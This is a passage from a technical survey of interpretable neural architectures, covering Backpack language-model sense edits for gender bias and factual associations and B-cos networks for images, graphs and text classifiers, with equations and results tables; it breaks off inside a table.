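The transformer is a weak baseline here because the researchers edited only its word embeddings. Its 12 layers run after that edit and can recover the stereotype from whatever else the embedding of "nurse" contains. Fine-tuning the transformer or changing its later hidden states would have provided a stronger baseline. The Backpack was also less biased before any editing, and Hewitt and colleagues have no strong hypothesis about why.

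The prompts are also narrow, since each contains only one profession and some are almost identical ("My CEO believes" and "My CEO believes that"). Hewitt and colleagues did not measure side effects in this experiment, but there must be some. For example, sense 10 of "nurse" raises the score of "professional" even more than that of "She", so deleting it also makes "professional" less likely.

### Later tests of the bias edit

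Skianis and colleagues measured the side effects of editing as well as its effect on gender bias. For each of 20 profession nouns, they found the sense with the largest difference between its scores for "he" and "she" and edited it in six prompts. Bias here is the average gap between the log-probabilities of the two pronouns. Deleting the sense left most of the bias in place, reducing the gap by 14%, 31% and 25% in ordinary Backpacks with 70, 170 and 350 million parameters, respectively. In the 170-million-parameter model, the gap fell from 1.74 to 1.20, which corresponds to typical odds falling from about 5.7 to 1 to about 3.3 to 1.

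To measure damage, they calculated the KL divergence, which is how far one probability distribution is from another, over the non-gendered vocabulary before and after the edit. It was small, 0.052 for the 170M model. They also report that perplexity on general text changed by less than 0.004. That is weaker evidence, because the 20 nouns make up so little of the text that perplexity would hardly change even if the edits ruined the predictions after them.

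Skianis and colleagues' variant of the Backpack, which allows negative weights, suits a stronger edit that forces the gendered sense to count against its usual pronoun. At 170M parameters, this edit lowered the variant's gap from 1.92 to 1.16 with a divergence of 0.056, and the ordinary Backpack's gap from 1.74 to 1.19 with a divergence of 0.173. The two models ended up about equally biased, but the variant's divergence was about a third as large. The advantage also appeared at 350M parameters but reversed at 70M, and the researchers edited only one model of each kind at each size. Negative weights also make the effect of deleting a sense harder to predict. If a sense has a positive weight in one sentence and a negative weight in another, deleting it shifts the model's pronoun preference in opposite directions.

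The Chinese word for a profession usually has two or more characters, so the association may belong to any of them. Sun and Hewitt removed sense 15 from one character of each word. This table uses the same bias ratio as the original English experiment.

| Word | Backpack before | Sense 15 removed | Transformer before | Gender direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier | 58.13 | 21.34 | 70.32 | 55.55 |
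| Police | 23.62 | 9.47 | 20.93 | 20.47 |
| Actor | 4.92 | 4.13 | 6.58 | 6.19 |
| Teacher | 4.69 | 3.65 | 2.45 | 2.40 |

The edit helped most with the most biased words. But removing the sense from both characters worked less well than removing it from only one. Sun and Hewitt also found no single sense that worked for every word. Weakening sense 3 helped with "police" but not with the other words. They suspect that information about gender is spread over several senses.

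They also shifted the emphasis within a word. The Chinese word for "beach" combines a character for sand with one for shore. When they multiplied the senses of the "sand" character by four, while holding the word's total contribution constant, the character for "castle" became 1.42 times as likely to appear and the one for "sea" became 0.62 times as likely. Amplifying the "shore" character instead made "sea" 1.24 times as likely.

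Afzali, Velae and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a search engine in *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture*. They trained the 170M Backpack to rank passages, found the two sense numbers that best separate pairs such as "he" and "she", and halved those senses for every word. A measure of gender imbalance in the top ten results fell from 0.064 to 0.053, and ranking quality fell from 0.334 to 0.325 (a comparable GPT-2 ranker scored 0.316). However, their ranker passes the weighted sum through a small nonlinear network, so although halving a sense changes the sum predictably, the effect on a passage's score depends on the rest of the sum.

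### Replacing Apple with HP

Hewitt and colleagues' third experiment changes a fact. They edited the senses of "MacBook" so that the model would associate the word with HP instead of Apple. Let $r$ be the embedding of "Apple" and $a$ the embedding of "HP". Each sense vector $C$ of "MacBook" becomes

$$\tilde C = C + \frac{C^\top r}{\lVert r\rVert^2}\left(\frac{a}{\phi} - r\right), \qquad \phi = \frac{\lVert a\rVert^2}{\lVert r\rVert^2}.$$

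Subtracting the $r$ term removes the part of $C$ that points towards "Apple", and the $a$ term puts a matching amount of "HP" in its place. If the two embeddings are perpendicular, the new scores are

$$\tilde C^\top r = 0, \qquad \tilde C^\top a = C^\top a + C^\top r .$$

"HP" therefore gains exactly the score that "Apple" loses. A sense that scored "Apple" at 4 and "HP" at −1 would now score them at 0 and 3, while a sense that scored "Apple" at 0 would not change at all. (The paper's formula divides by the squared length of a sense vector of "Apple" instead of $\lVert r\rVert^2$. This is probably a misprint, since the formula would then not be the projection that the text describes.)

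In one sample, the edited model writes about the MacBook and continues, "but HP has continued with its Linux-based computing strategy". In another, after a similar edit, it puts the quarterback Tom Brady on the Colts instead of the Patriots. The paper shows three samples and does not report how often the edit works or whether it damages other knowledge about MacBooks. The edit works in only one direction, because it leaves the sense vectors of "Apple" unchanged, along with any tendency they have to predict "MacBook".

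### Learning an edit from one example

In these experiments, a person has to find the right sense and decide how to change it. *Model Editing with Canonical Examples*, a later paper from Hewitt's group, automates both steps and tests the results. For each behaviour, the model gets one simple example, such as "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis". To succeed, the edited model must then give the right name a probability of at least 20% in more natural text, such as a paragraph about Mauritius that leads up to its capital. The edits may raise the model's loss on general text by at most 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001%.

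The method, *sense fine-tuning*, selects about ten of the roughly 800,000 sense vectors for each example. It picks those with high weights on the example compared with their usual weights on ordinary text, and trains only those vectors. For a sense vector $c$ with weight $\alpha_{tc}$ in the prediction of the correct token $y_t$, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_c \mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \alpha_{tc}\Big(E_{y_t} - \sum_v p_v E_v\Big).$$

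Training therefore moves the vector towards the embedding of the correct token and away from the average embedding of the tokens the model predicted. When the researchers edited a Backpack to predict Yaren as the capital of Nauru, the method selected senses of "aur", a piece of "Nauru", and raised their scores for the pieces of "Yaren".

The researchers compared this with training all of the Backpack's parameters and with LoRA, which trains a small, restricted change to some of the model's matrices. The table gives the average improvement in success rate over six tasks, in percentage points. The last three columns are for the much larger GPT-J.

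| Allowed rise in loss | Backpack: all parameters | Backpack: LoRA | Backpack: senses | GPT-J: all parameters | GPT-J: LoRA | GPT-J plus Backpack edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.7 | 3.4 | 8.6 | 11.5 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| 0.01% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 2.3 | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| 0.001% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 4.1 |

Sense fine-tuning clearly performs best on the Backpack, especially under the strict limits. But two tasks account for almost four-fifths of the 4.8-point gain at the strictest limit. Balancing "he" and "she" improved by 12.0 points, and choosing the right form of rare verbs by 10.6. Success on capitals rose only from 9.9% to 12.5%, and success on recent facts barely improved. The method seems better at changing the balance between two words than at teaching facts.

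An edit that applies in every context can also change predictions it shouldn't. The researchers tested whether a model that had learned a country's capital could still name another city in that country after reading a paragraph describing that city. Across such tests, sense fine-tuning did more damage than the other two methods at the two looser limits, but almost none at the strictest.

The paper also shows that ordinary transformers can be much easier to edit when the editing method gets more detailed information. MEMIT, a method for changing facts in a transformer, improved success on capitals by only 2.7 points in a 6.9-billion-parameter model when it received the same plain examples. When the researchers also marked which words named the country, the gain was 21.0 points. That gain was measured on a different model and under the 0.01% limit, so it can't be compared directly with the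 Backpack's 4.3 points on the same task.

### Using the edits in larger models

GPT-J has no sense vectors, so the researchers edited a Backpack and added the resulting change in its logits to GPT-J's:

$$\ell_y^{\text{new}} = \ell_y^{\text{GPT-J}} + \beta\,\big(\ell_y^{\text{edited}} - \ell_y^{\text{original}}\big).$$

This is possible because the two models use the same tokens. $\beta$ is as close to 1 as the loss limit allows. The edited and original Backpacks give their senses identical weights, so the compute-intensive transformer inside them needs to run only once. The correction is still an exact sum over the edited senses, even though GPT-J's own logits are not.

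At the strictest limit, this improved GPT-J by 4.1 points, while editing GPT-J directly with LoRA improved it by 1.0. At the looser limits, the best direct method did better. The researchers tried 25 combinations of settings for sense fine-tuning on the Backpack, but only ten for each direct method on GPT-J. They found every method very sensitive to its settings, so the extra tuning may explain some of the lead at the strictest limit.

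Cruz and Aji can edit senses inside a larger model directly, because they add a weighted sum of senses to the hidden state of a frozen transformer. They asked the model for a substitute for a word in a sentence, such as "story" for "article", and multiplied the contribution of one of the word's senses by 1.2. When they chose the sense that best matched the model's top predictions, the substitutes that people had suggested became more likely in 89.8% of 5,161 cases, compared with 50.6% for a randomly chosen sense. But the average increase was only about 0.1% of the previous probability, so a substitute with a probability of 5% would rise to about 5.006%.

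## B-cos networks: exact input contributions through alignment

A Backpack's sum starts at the sense vectors and takes as given the weights that a transformer computes for them. B-cos networks, first developed for images, extend the sum to the whole computation, from pixels to class scores.

### An exact sum that looks like noise

Many ordinary networks alternate linear layers with ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. On any one input, each ReLU either passes its number on unchanged or outputs zero. The whole network therefore acts on that input as one matrix plus a constant vector:

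$$y(x) = W(x)\,x + b(x).$$

The vector $b(x)$ comes from the biases, the constants that layers add to their outputs. Without biases, the output is exactly $W(x)\,x$, and the network is called a *dynamic linear model*. Input $i$ contributes $W_{ci}(x)\,x_i$ to the score of class $c$, and these contributions add up to the score.

A toy network might compute $\max(0,\,2x_1 - x_2) - \max(0,\,x_1 + x_2)$. At $x = (3, 1)$ both maxima are positive, so the output is $x_1 - 2x_2$, with $x_1$ contributing 3 and $x_2$ contributing −2. At $x = (1, 3)$ the first maximum is zero, so the output is $-x_1 - x_2$, with $x_1$ contributing −1 and $x_2$ contributing −3.

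In these networks $W(x)$ is also the gradient, so the contributions equal input times gradient. They are exact, but for photographs they usually look like scattered noise. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, illustrate one reason with two clusters of points. The weights that best separate a red cluster from a second cluster change direction when the second cluster moves, even if the red one doesn't. Such weights encode how to tell two classes apart, so they need not resemble either class.

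Biases cause a separate problem. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the gap between a network's two highest class scores came from $b(x)$. In some small image classifiers, $b(x)$ accounted for most of the gap, so a map of the pixels' contributions would have left out most of the reason for the prediction.

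### The B-cos unit

An ordinary unit computes the dot product $w^\top x$ of its weights and its input. A B-cos unit scales the weight vector to length 1, written $\hat w$, and multiplies the dot product by a power of the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \hat w^\top x \cdot |\cos(x, \hat w)|^{B-1}.$$

The designer chooses the number $B$. Let $x = (3, 4)$ and $w = (1, 0)$. The input has length 5 and the dot product is 3, so the cosine is 3/5 = 0.6. At $B = 1$ the factor is 1 and the output is 3. At $B = 2$ the factor is 0.6 and the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. A plain dot product with the weights (0.6, 0) would give the same output, so these are the unit's effective weights on this input, and the two entries of $x$ contribute 1.8 and 0.

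If the weights were (0.6, 0.8) instead, they would point in the same direction as the input, so the cosine would be 1 and the output would be 5 for every value of $B$.

### Why the weights come to resemble the inputs

The output of a B-cos unit can't exceed the length of its input. Training can increase an ordinary unit's output by making its weights longer, but it can increase a B-cos unit's output for a given input only by aligning the weights more closely with that input. A stack of B-cos layers also has a maximum output, which it reaches only if every unit is aligned with its input.

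Böhle and colleagues combine this limit with a loss that rewards high scores. Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. For the correct class, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma(\ell_c), \qquad \sigma(\ell) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\ell}},$$

and it keeps falling as the logit $\ell_c$ rises. Training therefore turns the weights towards patterns that images of the class have in common. (Softmax gives a weaker incentive to do this, because lowering the other classes' logits works just as well.) This incentive is called *alignment pressure*. A larger $B$ increases it. At a cosine of 0.6, a unit produces 60% of its maximum output when $B = 1$, 36% when $B = 2$ and 22% when $B = 3$.

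According to this argument, weights should align with useful patterns, but these may not be the patterns a person expects. Böhle and colleagues found several units in one network that responded to watermarks. The 500 images that most strongly activated one of these units came from only a fraction of the classes, so watermarks helped the network classify. For some images of gondolas and golf carts, the weights also matched the background.

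Some of the later networks drew large positive contributions for every class from the edges of the image, then used the object to lower the scores of the wrong classes. The contribution maps were correct, but they mostly highlighted the image borders. Böhle and colleagues fixed this by changing the training targets so that training pushed the scores of wrong classes toward zero rather than toward very negative numbers. The maps then highlighted the objects.

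### Collapsing the layers into one matrix

Every B-cos layer multiplies its input $a_j$ by a matrix $\tilde W_j(a_j)$ of effective weights. Applying several matrices in a row is the same as applying their product, so a network with $L$ layers computes

$$f(x) = \tilde W_L(a_L)\cdots\tilde W_2(a_2)\,\tilde W_1(x)\,x = W_{1\to L}(x)\,x .$$

Suppose the first layer has two units with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), $B = 2$, and the input is again (3, 4). The units output 1.8 and 3.2, with effective weights (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.8). A second-layer unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) is almost perfectly aligned with (1.8, 3.2). The cosine is 0.991, and the output is 3.61. Multiplying the effective weights of the two layers gives (0.357, 0.635), so the original inputs contribute 1.07 and 2.54, which add up to 3.61. (Other matrices would also turn this input into this output, a problem that a later section takes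 up.)

Computing every pixel's contribution takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Stopping the product at an earlier layer explains an internal feature instead, which is how Sivaprasad and colleagues get the pairs of heat maps in COMiX.

A contribution is a weight multiplied by an input value, so a black pixel, which is zero in all three colour channels, could never contribute anything if the network received only those channels. B-cos networks therefore receive both $r$ and $1-r$ for each colour value $r$, which makes six channels. This encoding also lets researchers display the rows of $W_{1\to L}(x)$ as colour pictures, which look like the object in the published examples.

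### Accuracy and localization on images

The 2022 networks contained no ReLU, max-pooling or normalization layers. To make up for this, Böhle and colleagues built each unit from two B-cos units and passed on the larger output. On ImageNet, the B-cos version of VGG-11 scored 69.6%, compared with 69.0% for the standard version, while B-cos versions of three other architectures scored 1.1 to 1.9 percentage points below their standard versions. With longer training, one of those three, DenseNet-121, matched the standard version's 74.4%. But the paired units double the number of parameters, and B-cos versions of about the same size as the standard DenseNet-121 scored 72.6% and 73.2%. The B-cos networks also took up to 60% longer to train and run.

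The 2023 paper restored normalization layers, without their biases, and added vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. Both papers test the explanations with the *grid pointing game*. The researchers arrange images from different classes in a grid, using only images that the network classifies correctly and with high confidence. For each class, they measure what share of the positive contributions falls on that class's image. A map that spread its contributions evenly would score 11% on a 3 × 3 grid and 25% on the 2 × 2 grids used for transformers.

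| Network | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, B-cos | Localization, B-cos contributions | Localization, integrated gradients on the B-cos network | Localization, integrated gradients on the standard network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 75.9% | 90.2% | 57.5% | 26.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 92.1% | 50.9% | 23.0% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.6% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 63.0% | 27.1% |
| Vision transformer, tiny | 70.3% | 60.0% | 69.8% | 57.6% | 39.8% |
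| Vision transformer, base | 75.3% | 74.4% | 74.6% | 55.2% | 42.1% |
| Vision transformer, base, with four convolutional layers first | 76.8% | 77.1% | 86.5% | 57.9% | 42.0% |

The first three rows are convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring pixels in each layer. B-cos lowers their accuracy by at most two points here, but it lowers the smallest transformer's by ten. The drop was also larger when Böhle and colleagues used a longer, more modern training recipe. ConvNeXt-Tiny, an architecture designed around that recipe, lost five points. They suggest that similar tuning for B-cos networks would recover some of the lost accuracy.

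The built-in contributions scored higher than integrated gradients on every network, even when both methods explained the same B-cos network. Of the other post-hoc methods, Grad-CAM also scored well, but it explains only the last stage of the network and its maps are coarse. LIME often scored well too, but its scores varied a lot and it needs hundreds of runs of the network for each explanation.

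The pointing game is a limited test of faithfulness. It measures where the contributions fall, not how removing the highlighted pixels changes the output. Its scores are also valid only if the network recognizes each image in the grid from that image alone, so a faithful map of a network that relied on image borders would score poorly. The high scores are still good evidence that alignment makes exact contributions easier to read.

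The effect of $B$ supports this. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, the localization scores rose considerably as $B$ increased. Accuracy fell from 93.5% at $B = 1$, where the network is an ordinary piecewise-linear one, to 93.2% at $B = 2$ and 92.4% at $B = 2.5$.

### Converting a trained network

Training every B-cos network from scratch wastes the work that has gone into existing networks. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, show that an ordinary convolutional network is already a B-cos network with $B = 1$, apart from its biases and the lengths of its weight vectors. They convert it in four steps:

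1. They adapt the first layer to six colour channels by giving half of each weight to the original channel and minus half to the inverted one. With normalized inputs, the outputs stay the same.
2. They keep the ReLUs, which are compatible with the sum, and leave the weight vectors at their trained lengths. A normalization layer after a B-cos layer cancels any difference in length anyway.
3. They set $B$ to 2 and all biases to zero.
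4. They train the network further on its original task so that it recovers from the third step.

Raising $B$ gradually, or letting the network learn it, worked no better than changing it at once. Before conversion, the localization score of a ResNet-18 was 21%. After further training, it was 34% with $B = 1$, 68% with $B = 1.25$ and 87% with $B = 2$, while accuracy stayed between 70.7% and 71.6%. But when Arya and colleagues used normalization layers that subtract a stored average, which acts as a hidden bias, localization fell from 87% to 29%, while accuracy fell by only half a point.

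| Network | Standard | Standard, with the same further training | B-cos from scratch | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 71.0% | 68.7% | 71.5% |
| ResNet-50, improved version | 80.9% | 77.7% | 75.9% | 77.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 76.1% | 73.6% | 76.3% |
| Vision transformer, tiny | 70.3% | 72.1% | 60.0% | 69.3% |
| Vision transformer, base | 75.3% | 75.8% | 74.4% | 75.3% |

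Averaged over 12 networks, the converted versions were 2.5 points more accurate than B-cos networks trained from scratch and reached the same accuracy about five times faster, not counting the original training. Arya and colleagues add that converted networks often beat the standard ones, but this is mostly an effect of the extra training. When standard networks got the same extra training, they beat the converted ones in 10 of the 12 cases, by 0.2 to 2.8 points. The extra training can also lower accuracy. The improved ResNet-50 dropped from 80.9% to 77.3% when converted, but the standard version dropped to 77.7% with the extra training alone, so the training accounts for most of the loss.

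They also converted CLIP, a model that matches images to descriptions, by training the converted version to reproduce the original's image vectors. CLIP can classify images without specific training for the task by comparing them with the class names. On ImageNet, its accuracy fell from 60% to 59% when the conversion used ImageNet pictures, and to 52% when it used a different set. On a test of car models, it fell from 54% to 37% with the ImageNet pictures and to 35% with the other set.

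The contribution maps for CLIP's actual output were diffuse. Arya and colleagues got much sharper maps by explaining a different quantity, an average that gives more weight to the parts of the image whose vectors best match the description. These maps help locate a cow in a picture, but they don't explain the model's score for the whole picture.

### Graph networks

A graph network processes items, called nodes, and the links between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In each layer, every node combines its own vector with those of its neighbours, and a small network transforms the result. In *B-cos GNNs*, Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026) point out that the prediction remains an exact sum of contributions from each feature of each node if nodes combine their vectors by addition and the small networks consist of B-cos layers.

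They tested the explanations on three tasks where they knew which nodes determined the right answer. In one, the network had to identify two halogen atoms and their positions on a benzene ring within a larger molecule. If $k$ nodes determined the answer, they compared those nodes with the $k$ nodes that had the highest contributions and computed the overlap, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Task | B-cos | Integrated gradients | GNNExplainer |
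|---|---|---|---|
| Five-node shapes in random graphs | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Halogens on benzene | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Handwritten digits as graphs | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.34 |

GNNExplainer, a popular post-hoc method for graphs, searches for a small set of links that preserves the prediction. It took about 300 milliseconds per graph, compared with about one millisecond for the B-cos contributions. Groß and colleagues acknowledge that these scores measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

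The B-cos network lost more accuracy on real molecules than on the artificial tasks. Its F1 score, a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 1, was 0.72 on a cancer-screening dataset, compared with 0.80 for the ordinary network. On an HIV dataset, the scores were 0.73 and 0.79. The B-cos network did better than the ordinary one on handwritten digits.

These networks have no ReLUs, so at $B = 1$ their layers are linear and they can't learn much. Raising $B$ to 2 improved F1 on the cancer data from 0.58 to 0.70, but raising it further made predictions slightly worse. Explanations on the artificial tasks kept improving up to $B = 3$. The best $B$ therefore depends on whether accuracy or readable contributions matter more.

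The method does not yet cover graph networks that combine neighbours by averaging or attention. It also does not assign contributions to features of the links, such as the type of a chemical bond. The network adds these features to the nodes' vectors, so they affect the score like a bias. For molecules with bond features, the nodes' contributions therefore may not add up to the whole prediction.

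### What the sum omits about attention

Vision transformers have a similar gap. They add a learned vector to each patch to mark its position, and Böhle and colleagues note that the pixel contributions are incomplete because part of the output comes from these vectors.

Attention raises a different difficulty. If the columns of $X$ are the vectors of the patches, Böhle and colleagues write an attention layer as

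$$\mathrm{Att}(X) = \underbrace{\mathrm{softmax}(X^\top Q^\top K X)}_{A(X)}\,V X = W(X)\,X ,$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are learned matrices. (They use the order of factors loosely. $V$ transforms each patch's vector, and $A(X)$ mixes the results across patches.) The attention scores $A(X)$ become part of the matrix $W(X)$, so the sum stays exact. But the patches also determine $A(X)$, and a patch gets no credit for this.

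Suppose patch A carries evidence of +4 for a class, patch B carries −4 and patch C carries 0. C's content causes the layer to weight the three patches by 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so the output is 3.2 − 0.4 + 0 = 2.8. If replacing C with a blank patch made the weights equal, the output would be 0. The entire score therefore depends on C, even though the explanation assigns C a contribution of zero.

The cosine factor in every B-cos unit has the same effect on a smaller scale. In the example with $x = (3, 4)$ and $w = (1, 0)$, the second input contributes 0 to an output of 1.8, but if it were 0 instead of 4, the vectors would be perfectly aligned and the output would be 3.

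## B-cos language models: word-level contributions in text classifiers

Wang and colleagues applied the B-cos design to text by converting three pretrained transformers, BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), into B-cos classifiers. Each class's logit is the exact sum of one contribution from each token, so a reader can see how much "superb" added to the score for "positive" in a particular review.

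### Converting a pretrained transformer

The image method of Arya and colleagues starts with a network that already performs its task. People who build text classifiers usually start with a model pretrained on general text and fine-tune it on their own task. Wang and colleagues therefore convert the model and fine-tune it at the same time:

1. They remove every bias, including those in the attention and normalization layers.
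2. They remove the activation function in the prediction head, the small network that turns the transformer's final vector into class scores.
3. They replace the linear layers with B-cos layers, which start from the pretrained weights. $B$ is 1.5 on two of their datasets and 1.25 on the third, compared with 2 for converted image networks.
4. They fine-tune the model on the task for five passes through the data, with binary cross-entropy as the loss.

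The rest of the transformer already fits the design, because each component multiplies its input by something that depends on the input. GELU, the activation function between BERT's layers, multiplies a number $z$ by $\Phi(z)$, which lies between 0 and 1 and is 0.84 at $z = 1$. A residual connection adds a layer's input $x$ to its output $W(x)\,x$, which gives $(W(x) + I)\,x$.

The activation functions in prediction heads are harder to treat this way. To write a sigmoid as a multiplication, we have to divide its output by its input, which gives a weight of about 50 at $z = 0.01$ and about −50 at $z = -0.01$. BERT's head uses tanh, for which the ratio stays close to 1 for small inputs, but computing it still requires dividing one number near zero by another. Wang and colleagues found that keeping these functions made their explanations numerically unstable.

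### What one token contributes

The whole network acts on the text as one matrix, so the logit of class $c$ is

$$\ell_c = \sum_i w_{ci}(X)^\top x_i ,$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $w_{ci}(X)$ is the part of the matrix that connects this token to class $c$. It depends on the whole text $X$. If a token's embedding is (0.5, −1.0, 0.2) and its weights for "positive" are (1.2, −0.6, 0.5), it contributes 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.3. (Real embeddings in these models have 768 numbers.)

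BERT adds a position vector to each token's word vector before the first layer. Wang and colleagues calculate contributions for the combined vector, so each token's contribution includes the effect of its position. The sum is therefore complete, unlike in the B-cos vision transformers. The markers that BERT places at the start and end of every text also get contributions.

These contributions differ from input times gradient, because a gradient also measures how the cosine in each B-cos unit would change. In the earlier example with $x = (3, 4)$, weights (1, 0) and $B = 2$, the two inputs contributed 1.8 and 0. Input times gradient gives 2.95 and −1.15, which also add up to 1.8. The second value is negative because raising the second input would turn $x$ further away from the weights.

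### The sequence pointing game

Wang and colleagues tested the explanations on three datasets: AG News (news items on four topics), IMDB (film reviews), and HateXplain (social media posts that people labelled as toxic or not toxic). They measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency by masking tokens and added a third test that leaves the text unmasked.

Their *sequence pointing game* adapts the grid pointing game from images to text. They take two texts from different classes, such as a sports story and a technology story, and cut both to the same length: 50 tokens for AG News, 256 for IMDB and 25 for HateXplain. They use only texts that the ordinary model still classifies correctly, with at least 75% confidence, after the cut. Then they join the two texts in random order and compute an explanation for each class.

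The score is the share of positive contributions that falls on the matching text, averaged over the two classes. For example, if the positive contributions to "sports" add up to 4.0 on the sports story and 1.0 on the technology story, the share for "sports" is 80%. If the share for "technology" is 70%, the score for this pair is 75%.

Attention weights always score exactly 50% on average, because they are the same for both classes. If 80% of the attention falls on the sports story, the scores are 80% for "sports" and 20% for "technology", which average to 50%.

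### Results on three datasets

This table compares explanations of ordinary fine-tuned BERT with the built-in contributions of B-cos BERT. All scores are percentages, and higher is better. Sequential integrated gradients is a version of integrated gradients for text. DecompX tracks each token's share of the computation from layer to layer.

| Explanation | AG News, compre&shy;hensiveness | AG News, pointing | IMDB, compre&shy;hensiveness | IMDB, pointing | HateXplain, compre&shy;hensiveness | HateXplain, pointing |
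|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 24.4 | 50.0 | 26.8 | 50.0 | 27.6 | 50.0 |
| Input times gradient | 15.3 | 45.4 | 18.3 | 49.4 | 19.2 | 47.2 |
| Sequential integrated gradients | 27.0 | 64.8 | 29.3 | 59.1 | 37.3 | 66.4 |
| LIME | 45.0 | 80.3 | 51.5 | 60.2 | 22.6 | 57.6 |
| DecompX | 52.2 | 84.5 | 57.9 | 63.3 | 44.9 | 66.8 |
| Shapley sampling | 44.0 | 82.9 | 58.3 | 71.3 | 44.9 | 67.2 |
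| B-cos contributions | 64.2 | 87.9 | 74.2 | 70.4 | 59.7 | 77.6 |

B-cos leads the best post-hoc method by 12 to 16 points on comprehensiveness. It also has the best sufficiency on every dataset. Its sufficiency scores are below zero (−1.3, −2.9 and −4.9), so the model tends to be more confident when given only the top-ranked words than when given the full text. B-cos falls behind only in the pointing game on IMDB, where it scores 70.4 and Shapley sampling on ordinary BERT scores 71.3.

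Wang and colleagues also compared B-cos with Saloss, a training method that adds a penalty to make an ordinary model's explanations more faithful. B-cos's lead was smaller in this comparison. On HateXplain, DecompX applied to a Saloss model reached a comprehensiveness of 58.7, one point below B-cos.

B-cos has the best score in 23 of 27 comparisons across the three converted models, counting both kinds of baseline. It scores best in all nine comparisons with DistilBERT but falls short in three of the nine with RoBERTa. The largest of these shortfalls is on HateXplain, where Shapley sampling on a Saloss model has a comprehensiveness of 55.8, compared with 51.3 for B-cos.

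### How much comes from the network

Each row of that table pairs an explanation method with a network, and the last row changes both. A later section discusses whether such scores are comparable at all. Wang and colleagues separated some of the causes of the differences in scores by changing one part of the design at a time on HateXplain.

| Network and explanation | Accuracy | Compre&shy;hensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Pointing |
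|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos BERT, built-in contributions | 78.6 | 59.7 | −4.9 | 77.6 |
| The same with $B = 1$ | 78.1 | 57.2 | −2.6 | 70.2 |
| The same with softmax cross-entropy as the loss | 79.0 | 49.2 | −7.9 | 79.2 |
| The same with biases and head activation kept | 77.7 | 52.2 | −3.8 | 74.3 |
| B-cos BERT, input times gradient | 78.6 | 44.9 | −0.6 | 53.6 |
| Ordinary BERT, contributions computed as in B-cos | 80.8 | 44.9 | 2.8 | 70.2 |

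Raising $B$ from 1 to 1.5 adds 2.5 points of comprehensiveness and seven points on the pointing game. The loss function matters more for comprehensiveness. With softmax cross-entropy instead of binary cross-entropy, B-cos would score 49.2, and its lead over the best post-hoc methods on ordinary BERT would shrink from 15 points to about four. But the other two measures improve with softmax cross-entropy, so binary cross-entropy does not make the explanations more faithful in general.

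The last row shows the B-cos formula applied to ordinary BERT, where its sum is incomplete because it leaves out the biases. The formula still matches DecompX and Shapley sampling on comprehensiveness and beats both on the pointing game.

An earlier version of the paper also applied post-hoc methods to the converted RoBERTa, which allows a comparison of explanations on the same network. These are the comprehensiveness scores:

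| Network and explanation | AG News | IMDB | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RoBERTa, Shapley sampling | 35.6 | 43.3 | 44.8 |
| B-cos RoBERTa, Shapley sampling | 55.3 | 74.3 | 51.5 |
| B-cos RoBERTa, built-in contributions | 62.5 | 75.2 | 51.3 |

On IMDB, changing the network raises the score for Shapley sampling by 31 points, and switching to the built-in contributions adds less than one more. On HateXplain, Shapley sampling scores slightly higher than the built-in contributions. The built-in contributions lead more clearly on the pointing game, by 14 points on AG News, 13 on IMDB and 3 on HateXplain. So a large part of the measured improvement on this model comes from training a network whose predictions depend on words in a way that any good method can detect.

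### Human ratings and cost

Earlier B-cos papers evaluated explanations only with automatic measures. Wang and colleagues asked five people to rate explanations of 100 short texts, 50 from AG News and 50 from HateXplain, on which B-cos BERT and ordinary BERT made the same prediction. Each text came with four explanations in random order, one from B-cos BERT and three from strong post-hoc methods applied to ordinary BERT. The raters scored from 1 to 5 how easily they could understand each explanation and how well it agreed with their own reasoning.

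B-cos received the highest average ratings on both questions, and the differences were statistically significant after a correction for six comparisons. The instructions may have favored B-cos, because they defined the top rating for understanding as an explanation that highlights "only the most relevant words", and B-cos networks tend to concentrate contributions on few words. The ratings also measure the plausibility of the explanations rather than their faithfulness to the model.

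B-cos explanations also take little time and memory to compute. On IMDB reviews, each one took 0.08 seconds and 2.8 GB of memory on an Nvidia H100 AI processor. DecompX, the next fastest method, took 0.76 seconds and 48 GB. LIME took 6.8 seconds, Shapley sampling took 37, and sequential integrated gradients took 67. With the 25 random orders Wang and colleagues used, Shapley sampling needs about 7,500 runs of the model for a 300-word review.

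### The loss of accuracy

In Wang and colleagues' tables, accuracy on HateXplain falls from 80.8% for ordinary BERT to 78.6% for B-cos BERT. That is a loss of about two percentage points, although they describe the loss on both HateXplain and AG News as about one. On IMDB, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 91.0%, so B-cos BERT makes about 50% more mistakes than ordinary BERT.

More training recovers some of this. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues converted BERT, pretrained it further on 25,000 Wikipedia sentences with the usual task of filling in masked words, and then fine-tuned it on IMDB.

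| Training on IMDB | Accuracy | Pointing game | Training steps to best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.1% | | 6,670 |
| B-cos, random starting weights | 88.3% | 60.9 | 4,330 |
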